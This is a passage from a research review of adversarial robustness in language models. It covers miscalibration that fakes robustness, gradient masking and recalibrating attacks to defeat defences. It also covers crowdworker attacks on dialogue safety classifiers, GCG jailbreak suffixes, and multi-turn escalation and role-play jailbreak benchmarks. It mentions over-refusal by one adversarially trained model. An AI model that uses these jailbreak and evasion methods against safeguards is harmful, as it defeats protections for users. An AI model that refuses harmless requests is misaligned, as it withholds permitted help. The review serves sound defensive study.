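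The perturbations may also train the wrong part of the model. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found inconsistent gains from adversarial training on tasks such as commonsense reasoning. They argue that current methods tend to produce weak adversarial examples that fool the decoder, the part that turns the encoder's output into a prediction. A model could learn to resist these examples by adjusting its last layers, and a changed word would still disturb the encoder's representation.

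TextFooler's similarity thresholds also affect the comparison. Morris and colleagues found that stricter thresholds make the attack far less successful, and *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) confirmed this. Zhu and Rao chose PGD for their loss curves partly because a text attack combines many strategies, and results under one may not hold under another.

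The disagreement matters for deciding when to stop training. Zhu and Rao's curves suggest stopping after an epoch or two, before the test loss under PGD has risen far. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments with Fast Adversarial Training, accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB nearly doubled between epochs 10 and 30. The results do not directly conflict, because the methods and datasets differ, but they show that a PGD loss curve is a poor guide to which epoch best resists word substitution. Zhu and Rao acknowledge that practitioners usually test with text attacks, and they call for studies of robust overfitting under those attacks. Until then, the safer way to choose an epoch is to run a text attack on held-out examples at several points in training.

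## Gains that come from miscalibrated confidence

TextFooler and similar attacks search by following changes in the model's confidence, so a defence can make the search fail just by altering that confidence. Miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, can therefore look like robustness.

### How the signal vanishes

Dividing a classifier's scores by a number *T*, called the temperature, before applying the softmax changes how confident the resulting probabilities are:

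$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Here *l*ᵢ is the score of class *i*, and *T* = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. Lowering the temperature *T* pushes the top class towards 100%, and raising it pushes all the classes towards equal probability. Neither changes which class has the highest score, so the predicted label stays the same.

Suppose a model's positive score for "A superb film" is 2 higher than its negative score. The table shows the probability of "positive" after some invented edits. The probabilities are rounded to seven decimal places, roughly the precision of the 32-bit numbers that models commonly use.

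| Edit | Score gap | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.01 | *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8807971 | 1.0000000 | 0.5000005 |
| Delete "A" | 1.9 | 0.8698915 | 1.0000000 | 0.5000005 |
| Delete "superb" | 0.5 | 0.6224593 | 1.0000000 | 0.5000001 |
| Replace two words | −0.5 | 0.3775407 | 0.0000000 | 0.4999999 |

At *T* = 1, the attacker can see that "superb" matters much more than "A". At *T* = 0.01, deleting either word leaves the confidence at exactly 1, so the attacker can't tell which word to change first. Replacing both words still flips the label at every temperature, but without that information the attacker can find the edit only by luck. At the highest temperature, a little of the information remains, but fewer than ten distinct 32-bit numbers lie between 0.5 and the original confidence.

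With two classes, rounding causes the whole problem. The probability always rises with the score gap, so in exact arithmetic the words would have the same ranking at every temperature. With more classes, temperature can change the ranking even in exact arithmetic.

### Gradient masking in text

Researchers who study image attacks call this kind of failure gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines it as occurring when a defence makes a model's gradients less useful, intentionally or not. The gradients may be missing or wrong, depend on randomness at test time, or be too small or too large to use. One warning sign is that attacks that don't use gradients work better than attacks that do. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), masking is among the most common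 reasons a defence appears to work and is later broken.

TextFooler doesn't compute gradients, but its ranking of words serves a similar purpose. It was unclear at first whether masking gradients would hinder such attacks. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and found that it made text models only slightly more robust. The paper suggests that masking had little effect because the attack used gradients only to rank words, and that other defences based on masking might also fail on text. Later experiments showed that disrupting the ranking can be enough to stop an attack.

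### Changing only the temperature

Those experiments are in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, by Raina, Tan and colleagues. They used the base versions of DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, and studied the illusion on Rotten Tomatoes (the film-review sentences that Wang and Lin call MR), AG News and a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. They added CoLA, QNLI and MRPC when they tested a remedy. They attacked the models with TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and BAE (which uses BERT to propose replacement words), all with TextAttack's default settings.

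In the simplest test, the researchers trained DeBERTa normally on Rotten Tomatoes, then changed only its temperature. Its clean accuracy was 89.0% at every temperature. The other figures are percentages too, and the attack figures give accuracy under attack.

| Version | Average confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.08 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
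| Underconfident | 50.00007 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Overconfident | 99.98 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |

All three versions assign the same label as each other to any given text, so an altered text that fools one fools the others. Yet the overconfident version appears three times as robust to TextFooler. Making the model overconfident also raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 45.8% with BERT and from 17.0% to 53.6% with RoBERTa. On AG News, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 84.8% when the model was made overconfident, and to 59.2% when it was made underconfident.

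Raina and colleagues also compared how each attack ranked each review's words for the unchanged and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Since Rotten Tomatoes has two classes, the difference in rankings probably comes from rounding.

### Overconfidence by accident

A defender can produce the same illusion without changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this while testing DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that combines the gradients from several perturbations of each text. It combines them because several perturbations may be equally bad, and a weight update that helps with one can hurt with another. DDi-AT models were almost always nearly 100% confident.

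The researchers traced this to gradient normalisation, which divides the gradient for the weights by its length before every update. (This is separate from the normalised search step in PGD.) Normalisation raised DDi-AT's average confidence from 96.98% to 99.97%. Gradient clipping, which shrinks only unusually large gradients, did not cause the problem. A likely explanation is that the gradient normally shrinks as the model fits its training data, but normalisation keeps restoring it to the same length, so the scores keep growing.

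Adding normalisation to other methods had the same effect. The table shows DeBERTa's percentage accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler before and after the researchers recalibrated the model for the attack.

| Training | Ordinary attack | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Training on DeepWordBug examples | 22.4 | 22.4 |
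| Plain, with normalisation | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD, with normalisation | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 |

PGD with normalisation appeared to triple the undefended model's accuracy, but recalibration removed the entire gain. Standard PGD kept its gains of 2.1 points under TextFooler and about 6 points under PWWS and DeepWordBug. The experiment used the same short default search as Wang and Lin's benchmark, so these gains might have been larger with a longer search.

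The tests also included ASCC, which scored 15.1% with standard training. With normalisation, it scored 54.3% before recalibration and 15.1% after. But the recalibrated scores and their spreads between seeds exactly match those of standard ASCC under all four attacks. Separately trained models would not produce such a match, so someone probably reused the numbers.

The illusion can also reverse a comparison between settings. In a further test of DDi-AT, the researchers varied the number of PGD steps used to find each perturbation.

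| PGD steps | PWWS, ordinary attack | PWWS, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 55.5 | 31.1 |
| 7 | 40.1 | 31.2 |

Of the DDi-AT models trained with three, five and seven steps, the three-step model is the least robust, although it scores best under the ordinary attack. With five or seven steps, DDi-AT has a real advantage of about 11 points over plain fine-tuning, which appears larger under the ordinary attack.

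### Two ways to recalibrate

Both corrections give the attacker a separate temperature, *T*ₐ. The attacker divides the model's scores by *T*ₐ, runs the attack on this rescaled copy and submits the altered texts to the original model. The original misclassifies every text that the copy misclassifies, because rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels.

The first correction chooses *T*ₐ by ordinary calibration on clean, labelled validation texts:

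$$T_a=\arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(y_i\mid x_i;T)$$

Temperature scaling finds the temperature at which a model's confidence best matches its accuracy, and it takes little compute. It reduced the overconfident DeBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 54.4% to 17.8%, the same as the unchanged model's.

Calibration barely helped the underconfident model, whose average confidence stayed at 50%. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent struggles because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. Another likely reason is that the gradient is close to zero, since a small change in temperature hardly affects the loss when the probabilities are almost equal. Trying a series of temperatures, each a tenth of the last, would avoid this problem.

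The second correction is to search directly for the temperature at which the attack works best. Accuracy under attack is high at both extremes of confidence and low in between, so a standard minimization method can find this temperature. The researchers ran DeepWordBug on validation texts at each temperature and used the best one for all four attacks. This lowered the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler to 17.8%. This correction is much slower because every temperature needs a new round of attacks, and the many similar queries could alert the owner of an online service.

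Only temperature scaling worked reliably. Platt scaling, which can adjust each class separately, left the underconfident model at 70.3% under TextFooler, and results varied by 18 points between seeds. Platt scaling can change which class has the highest score, so texts that fool the rescaled copy may not fool the original.

Both corrections need the model's scores, which an attacker who sees only probabilities rounded to 1 cannot recover. Such an attacker can instead attack a different model and reuse the altered texts. When the researchers attacked plain DeBERTa with TextFooler and passed the results to DDi-AT, it still classified 52.5% correctly. Hiding the scores may slow down a real attacker, but the same word changes would still fool the model. Temperature does not affect attacks that use only the predicted label.

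### High-temperature training

Training at a high temperature can also make a model more robust. With *T* = 200, a score gap of 2 gives almost equal probabilities, and the model needs a gap of 400 to reach 88% confidence. Training therefore pushes the class scores much further apart. Raina and colleagues suggest that an attacker then needs a larger change in the scores to flip the label. That can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every score by 200 would widen the gaps without changing any decisions. Training must also change how the scores respond to different words. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

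The trained model runs at the ordinary temperature, where the wide gaps between its logits make it extremely overconfident. DeBERTa trained this way on Rotten Tomatoes scored 56.6% under an ordinary TextFooler attack and 26.8% after recalibration. The comparable model trained at *T* = 1 scored 18.8% after recalibration, so only 8 points of the apparent gain of about 38 are real. Doubling the epochs at *T* = 1 left the score at 18.8%, so longer training would not have produced the same gain.

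High-temperature training also improved the adversarially trained models. With both methods combined, and after recalibration, PGD scored 24.6% against TextFooler, FreeLB 25.2%, training on DeepWordBug examples 26.9% and ASCC 27.4%. None of these differs clearly from the 26.8% for high-temperature training alone, which varied by 4.6 points between seeds, so adversarial training added little or nothing once the temperature was high.

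The benefit was less consistent on other datasets. The table gives DeBERTa's recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler at *T* = 1 and at the best-scoring higher temperature.

| Dataset | Best higher temperature | Accuracy at *T* = 1 | Accuracy at best temperature | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 200 | 18.8 | 26.8 | −1.0 |
| CoLA | 10 | 5.4 | 9.2 | +0.5 |
| QNLI | 50 | 20.7 | 23.5 | −0.2 |
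| MRPC | 10 | 38.8 | 43.9 | +0.8 |
| Tweets | 200 | 6.5 | 11.8 | −7.1 |

The researchers chose the best temperature after seeing the results, which overstates the gains, and on QNLI and MRPC the gain is similar to the spread between seeds. On MRPC, raising the temperature further to 50 reduced accuracy under attack to 31.9%, below the starting point. On AG News, every higher temperature made the model less robust to TextFooler, with accuracy falling from 29.5% to 23.5% at *T* = 20. But when the researchers trained on about a tenth of the AG News data, the same temperature raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%, a reversal they could not explain.

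These gains were reported after only the first correction. The second, a search for the most damaging temperature, might have reduced them further, although the two corrections gave nearly the same result for other overconfident models.

### Flooding has not had this test

Raina and colleagues did not test flooding, TAVAT, InfoBERT or label smoothing. There seems to be no published test of whether flooding's gains survive recalibration.

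Flooding affects a model's confidence. On CIFAR-10 images, *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (2020) found that flooding gave the smallest calibration error of the methods compared, while label smoothing made calibration worse. *AdaFlood* (2023) reports that iFlood, which floods each example separately, was badly calibrated at high confidence on CIFAR-100. This is expected because iFlood discourages confidence above a limit set by the flood level. A level of 0.1 puts that limit at about 90%.

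Miscalibrated confidence could make flooding's gain over plain fine-tuning look larger or smaller than it is. False robustness is strongest when a model's confidence is extremely high or low, and a model that flooding holds near 90% confidence gives the attacker a clear signal. A plain model trained for many epochs may be closer to 100%, so recalibration might lower the baseline's score more than flooding's. But ordinary flooding controls only the average loss of a batch, so the model could still be extremely confident about most texts.

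The missing experiment is to attack a plain model and a flooded one at a range of temperatures and compare the lowest accuracy of each. It might also help settle the conflicting results on whether flooding works at all.

Label smoothing needs the same test, because *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) found that training image models with softened labels shrinks their internal features, which has an effect similar to temperature scaling.

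### Whether recent evaluations apply the check

Raina and colleagues recommended calibration as a minimum for every robustness evaluation, but there is little sign that it has become routine. Wang and Lin cite their paper and include high-temperature training in the 2025 benchmark, but use TextAttack's default attacks and describe no recalibration. Their scores for PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and Flooding-X therefore also lack the calibration check.

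The omission matters most for high-temperature training, which has some of the best results in the benchmark. Wang and Lin trained BERT at *T* = 10 on film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 35.3%, a gain of 31 points. Raina and colleagues used the same model, temperature, reviews and attack, but with recalibration they found a rise from 21.0% to 25.9%, or 5 points. Other training settings differed, but most of the larger gain probably came from miscalibrated confidence rather than robustness.

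Wang and Lin attribute the gain to softer, better-calibrated predictions, but that describes the model during training. If the temperature returns to 1 for testing, as in the original method, the predictions become more extreme. Their variant, TTSO++, adds half the entropy of the prediction to a base temperature of 10. With two classes, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. With BERT, TTSO++ beats the fixed temperature by one to three points, but such a small adjustment is unlikely to explain much of that lead.

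The same doubt applies to some work on images. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks after training at high temperatures. Gradient masking would produce the same result, so this finding alone does not show that the models are robust.

Some recent studies of safety classifiers use temperature scaling to answer a different question. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) recalibrated prompt-injection detectors to see whether poor calibration explained their false alarms. A fine-tuned DeBERTa wrongly flagged 38.3% of difficult harmless inputs both before and after recalibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that temperature scaling cannot change whether a classifier gives two paraphrases different labels at a threshold of 0.5. Both studies count errors on texts chosen in advance, so neither involves an adversarial search that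 overconfidence could disrupt.

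## Dialogue models and dialogue safety classifiers

The meaning of a message in a conversation depends on what came before it, whereas a film review stands alone and has one correct label. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless on its own but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" A safety classifier for dialogue therefore has to judge each message in its context. Attackers in a dialogue can also write a new message instead of swapping words in an old one, and they can change tactics after each reply.

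### When there is no single right reply

Adversarial training computes the loss against a correct answer *y*. For a chatbot, *y* is usually a reply that one person happened to write. A perturbation that raises the loss may only have made the model assign more probability to a different reply that is just as good.

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) had this problem with models that answer technical questions about Ubuntu, an operating system. They scored replies by how well the technical verbs matched those in the human reply. Their main model scored only 5.94 out of 100 on ordinary questions, so the score is useful for comparing models but is weak evidence of how good the replies are.

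Automatically paraphrasing the questions cut the score to 4.25, and training on paraphrased questions brought it back up to 5.89. Training on five kinds of harmless edit together also raised the score on unaltered questions from 5.94 to 6.74.

Other edits ought to change the reply. When Niu and Bansal negated the main verb of a question, the model's replies matched the original human reply as well as before (6.06), so it was ignoring the negation. They added a penalty to the loss:

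$$\max\big(0,\; M + \log P(t\mid a) - \log P(t\mid s)\big)$$

Here *t* is the original reply, *s* the original input, *a* the negated input and *M* a margin of 0.1. The penalty disappears only when negation makes the original reply clearly less likely. With this training, the score on negated questions fell to 5.01, as it should, and the score on ordinary questions was 6.07. PGD and FreeLB have no such term and teach a model only to ignore changes, but a dialogue model also needs to respond to changes that alter the meaning.

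### Build it Break it Fix it

Dinan and colleagues had people attack a classifier of offensive messages, then retrained it on the messages that got through.

1. Build: fine-tune BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive.
2. Break: ask crowdworkers for messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe. They get two tries for each of five points.
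3. Fix: add the successful messages to the training data and train a new classifier.
4. Repeat, now requiring each message to fool both the first classifier and the latest one.

In each of three adversarial rounds, workers wrote 1,000 messages intended to beat a classifier. For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to beat. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of these comparison messages, 2.6% of the messages from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. The adversarial messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

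The table gives F1 for the offensive class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags).

| Test data | First classifier | Retrained on ordinary messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
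| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Adversarial messages, third round | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design, since workers could submit only messages that the first classifier missed. Comparing the two retrained models is more informative. Both models had the same number of new examples, but the adversarial examples helped far more against later attacks.

The five-point loss on Wikipedia comments came from false alarms. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. These figures imply that the number of harmless comments flagged as offensive rose by a factor of about two and a half.

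Live attacks give better evidence of robustness than a fixed test set. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 against the first classifier, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average rose to 2.89, although the target was the best classifier so far. That classifier judged only the last message, so workers could write messages that were offensive only in context.

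The size of this setback is uncertain because two of the paper's figures for the conversation round conflict. The appendix reports that 76.8% of the messages in that round fooled both classifiers. With two independent tries per point, that rate would give a score of about 4.7, not 2.89. The same calculation closely fits the three earlier rounds, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Each is still well above the corresponding figure for the third round.

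After training on 3,000 of these context-dependent messages, BERT scored 59.0 without the context. With the context, it scored 66.4 when the input marked where the new message began and 60.5 when it didn't. A simpler classifier that averages word vectors did worse with context (23.6) than without it (37.1), because averaging mixes the message with the context.

### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers attack the chatbot instead of the classifier. The workers held 14-turn conversations with a bot, tried to goad it into unsafe replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those.

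Workers got better at eliciting unsafe replies as a conversation went on. In a statistical model of the results, each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%, which compounds to a fivefold increase between the bot's first and last replies. Xu and colleagues think workers were discovering the weaknesses of their particular bot.

Adding BAD to the training data of a classifier with 622 million parameters raised its F1 on BAD's test set from 60.7 to 80.8. F1 fell slightly on other data, from 84.8 to 83.3 on Wikipedia comments and from 85.9 to 83.9 on the Build it Break it Fix it messages. A version given only the last message still reached 78.3 on BAD, so most of the gain came from the adversarial examples and only 2.5 points from context. Context mattered more in Dinan and colleagues' data, probably because their workers were attacking a classifier that couldn't use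 context.

The classifier protects a chatbot by checking the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the bot changes the subject. Human judges rated replies in 180 adversarial conversations. The unprotected bot, with 2.7 billion parameters, replied safely 55.0% of the time. This rose to 78.2% with Dinan and colleagues' classifier, 87.2% with Xu and colleagues' own classifier, and 94.4% with the one trained on BAD. People found the protected bot about as engaging as the unprotected one, and it rarely changed the subject in friendly conversation. However, the test conversations came from attacks on a range of bots, so nobody was adapting their attacks to the finished system.

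Xu and colleagues also tried to avoid using a separate classifier at run time. They used one beforehand to find unsafe exchanges in the chatbot's training data, replaced the replies with a change of subject and trained on the edited data. On conversations from Reddit, an automatic check flagged 0.9% of this bot's replies, compared with 10.0% before, but the bot changed the subject 66.1% of the time. It did so only 0.2% of the time in a set of friendlier conversations.

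### Random suffixes as a cheap substitute

Human attackers are slow, and so are optimised attacks on chat models. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Howe and colleagues used against classifiers, can also find a suffix of tokens that makes a chat model answer a harmful request. Finding one suffix that works across many requests and models can take over ten days on several high-end graphics cards, which rules out generating thousands for training.

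Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, used random text instead. Their Adversarial Prompt Shield, a 66-million-parameter classifier built on a compressed version of BERT, screens messages before they reach a chat model. It reads the latest message and up to seven earlier ones. To create training data, they appended random strings to existing examples and kept their labels. One version used ten random words, and two others used ten or twenty items, each equally likely to be a word or a punctuation mark.

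They tested the shield on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, with GCG suffixes attached. The table gives the attack success rate in percent against three open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each.

| Protection | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 88.7 | 61.3 |
| Shield trained without random suffixes | 67.0 | 51.7 | 43.5 |
| Shield trained with twenty-item suffixes | 40.0 | 28.0 | 24.8 |

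The reduction of "up to 60%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. On Falcon, the rate fell from 88.7% with no classifier to 28.0% with the adversarially trained one, a drop of 60.7 points, or 68% in relative terms. The same classifier without random suffixes removes 37 of those points, so the adversarial training accounts for about 24.

Mean F1 over seven ordinary test sets fell only slightly, from 77.1 to 75.0. On the same test sets with ten random words attached, it rose from 52.6 to 73.3. But plain harmful requests with no suffix, the kind a real user is most likely to send, succeeded against Falcon 22.0% of the time with the shield trained on twenty-item suffixes, compared with 9.6% with the original shield. An operator who expects few optimised attacks might reasonably prefer the original.

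Kim and colleagues optimised the GCG suffixes against the chat models, not against the shield. An attacker who could also query the shield might find suffixes that defeat both, but they didn't test this.

The success rates are rough because an attack counted as a success unless the reply contained one of 29 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", or the shield blocked the request. Kim and colleagues checked 100 of Vicuna's replies by hand and found about 27 wrong labels. Eleven replies labelled as successes were harmless, and sixteen labelled as failures contained harmful material, often alongside a warning.

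### Random noise in conversation entailment

Perturbing a model's internal vectors avoids the need for attack data altogether. Yang, Krawec and Wu (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense for Conversation Entailment Task*, tried a simple form of this on a task in which the model reads a dialogue and decides whether a given statement follows from it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with the loss

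$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{noise}}$$

where the second term is the loss after adding random Gaussian noise. The attack swaps words in the statement for near neighbours and leaves the dialogue alone. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 73.8 | 60.0 |
| Noise loss, α = 0.25 | 71.5 | 57.0 |
| Noise loss, α = 0.5 | 72.1 | 61.0 |
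| Noise loss, α = 0.75 | 59.9 | 51.2 |
| Further training on attacked texts | 67.4 | 65.1 |

The results give only weak support to Yang and colleagues' conclusion that noise improves robustness. The test set has 172 examples, so the one-point gain at α = 0.5 is about two examples, and the standard error of each score is nearly 4 points. The other two settings did worse than plain fine-tuning. Training on attacked texts gave a larger gain under attack, but it lowered the score on unaltered examples by about 6 points and requires knowing the attack.

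The name "embedding perturbation loss" is misleading because the method doesn't change the word embeddings. The paper's text describes adding noise to the output of RoBERTa's last layer, but its formula adds the noise to the class scores. Either way, the layers below never process a perturbed input. The noise is also chosen without using the gradient, and Miyato and colleagues had already found that random noise is far less effective than a gradient step.

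The attack is also crude. It can swap up to 90% of the words in a statement and accepts neighbours with a cosine similarity as low as 0.3, whereas TextFooler requires at least 0.7. Many of these swaps must change the meaning. A gentler version raised accuracy, because the model answered "true" too often and the swaps changed some of its wrong answers to "false".

### Does a longer conversation make a model less safe?

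Recent work on dialogue safety mostly tests large chat models over several turns. Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,053 conversations in English and Chinese for *SafeDialBench*. Each conversation has 3 to 10 turns and uses one of seven styles of jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to do something it should refuse. Some start with harmless topics and drift towards harmful ones, while others build a false argument or use role play. A language model scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the whole conversation receives the lowest of these scores. This automatic scoring agreed with human experts over 80% of the time. Of the 19 models tested, Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%.

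SafeDialBench supplies the earlier turns of each conversation, which makes the comparison fair because every model faces the same text, but the attacker can't adapt. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) let the conversation develop instead. One language model plays a user with a given background who presses for a particular kind of harm, and the model under test plays an AI companion. Over 1,300 settings and ten models, the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. At seven turns, the share ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

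More turns also give a model more chances to fail, so these totals don't show that each reply becomes riskier. Liao and colleagues report that, of the seven-turn conversations that turned unsafe, 16.4% did so at the first reply, 43.6% after the third and 15.9% at the sixth or seventh. Combining these shares with the overall rate gives an approximate risk per turn for conversations that had been safe until then.

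| Turn | Approximate risk per turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 6% |
| 4–5 | 5% |
| 6–7 | 3% |

The risk peaks early and then declines, partly because the weakest models have already failed. But a single-turn test would miss most failures, since 83.6% began after the first turn. The first reply was unsafe less often in long conversations (4.6%) than in one-turn conversations (9.8%), probably because a simulated user with only one message has to apply pressure immediately.

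*MultiBreak* (2026) compares the two formats more directly and finds that harmful requests succeed more often when spread over several turns than when made in a single adversarial prompt. The prompts are also written differently, though, so the formats differ in more than length. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) likewise attributes the drop in safety during its long conversations to both their length and the escalating attacks.

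Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare because judges disagree about whether partial progress towards a harmful answer counts as success. *MT-JailBench* (2026) held the other conditions fixed and found that the measured success of multi-turn attacks changed substantially with the judge. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in scoring by stock phrases. Using a language model as judge reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it.

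### Defences that follow the conversation

Some recent defences update the idea behind Build it Break it Fix it. Liao and colleagues made two training examples from each unsafe conversation: one that stops just before the first unsafe reply, labelled safe, and one that includes that reply, labelled unsafe. A classifier trained on these pairs learns where a conversation becomes unsafe. Their CompanionGuard had an F1 score of 68.3, averaged over the categories, which was 31 points above gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a general safety classifier. Much of that lead may come from training on conversations like those in the benchmark, as with the classifier trained on BAD.

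*Defensive M2S* (2026) trains safety classifiers on compressed conversations instead of full ones. SaFeR-Steer uses multi-turn attacks to train the chat model itself, which handles both images and text. On a separate benchmark, its 3-billion-parameter model had a lower attack success rate at every conversation length tested, and an overall safety index rose from 0.50 to 0.81.

Another approach is to leave the chat model unchanged and choose among its possible replies. In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) have the model write several guesses at what the user wants. A small trained scorer, the critic, estimates *Q*, the long-run reward of acting on each guess. The system picks a guess with probability proportional to *e* to the power of *Q*, then chooses among several replies in a similar way. The system earns reward for helping harmless users and for staying safe with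 everyone.

Their robust version scores each guess by

$$\beta Q - (1-\beta)\,\delta$$

where δ adds up how far the reward exceeds that of the worst guess at each turn. Subtracting an advantage looks odd at first. But if *M* is the total for the worst guesses, then δ = *Q* − *M*, and the score equals (2β − 1)*Q* + (1 − β)*M*. With β above one half, the system therefore prefers guesses that do well and lead to conversations in which even a wrong guess does little damage.

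Belaire and colleagues compared this system with CAT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr given continuous adversarial training (training on perturbed embeddings). In the tests, a simulated user escalated its requests over several turns. The figures are percentages.

| | CAT | Robust critic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, CARES-18K (medical) | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| Attacks resisted, WildJailbreak | 30.0 | 69.0 |
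| Attacks resisted, HarmBench | 26.2 | 68.1 |
| Harmless requests completed, CARES-18K | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Harmless requests completed, WildJailbreak | 65.0 | 90.0 |

CAT does well only on the medical requests, and it completes fewer of the harmless ones, which suggests some over-refusal. The comparison leaves out plain Zephyr, so it can't show whether embedding training helped or hurt. It also favours the critic, which was trained on the same kind of reward used to score the test. The critic transferred to a newer model without retraining it. GPT-5.4-mini resisted 45.9% of the medical attacks alone and 75.5% with the critic, and still completed 96.2% of harmless requests.

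### The baselines that nobody has tried

There seem to be no published results for PGD, FreeLB or flooding on either the Build it Break it Fix it data or BAD. Dinan et al., Xu et al. and Kim et al. all changed the training text. Yang et al. used random noise, which is neither PGD nor FreeLB. CAT applies a related idea, but to a chat model that writes replies rather than a classifier that judges them.

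Embedding methods may help less here than against word substitution. A small perturbation can approximate the effect of swapping in a synonym, but the workers who fooled Dinan and colleagues' classifier wrote new sentences with new ideas. Flooding might at least limit false alarms by keeping the classifier from becoming overconfident, though this is also untested.

The experiment would be easy to run, since the classifiers are small and the data is public. Any gain from PGD, FreeLB or flooding has to be measured against a second plain BERT, trained in exactly the same way as the first but with a new random seed. The first classifier scores zero on the adversarial messages only because workers selected them to beat it, so the second would probably score above zero.

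## Training chat models to refuse under embedding attacks

A chat model writes its answer token by token instead of picking one label from a short list as a classifier does, and an attacker wants that answer to be harmful. Continuous adversarial training adapts the PGD search to this problem by perturbing the embeddings of a harmful request and training the model to refuse anyway. CAT, the baseline in Belaire and colleagues' multi-turn tests, is one such method.

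### From a wrong label to a harmful answer

PGD attacks a classifier by raising the loss on the correct label. With two classes, this also makes the wrong label more likely. But a chat model can depart from a refusal in many ways, most of them harmless, such as writing nonsense. Training therefore uses a targeted adversary, which is optimized to make one particular harmful answer more likely.

Let *X* be the embeddings of a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer and *r* a refusal. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The adversary looks for

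$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon\ \text{for each token } i}\ \log p_\theta(h\mid X+\delta)$$

The training loss has three terms, a combination that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*.

- The toward loss, −log *p*(*r* | *X* + δ*), falls as the refusal becomes more likely.
- The away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
- The utility loss is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, without perturbations.

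Without the utility loss, a model could satisfy the other two terms by refusing every message.

### Attack success rate and the judge

To calculate a chat model's attack success rate, one has to decide which of its answers to harmful requests are harmful. HarmBench supplies the requests and a language model fine-tuned to label the answers. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), this model's labels match human labels about as well as GPT-4's do. It still mislabels some answers.

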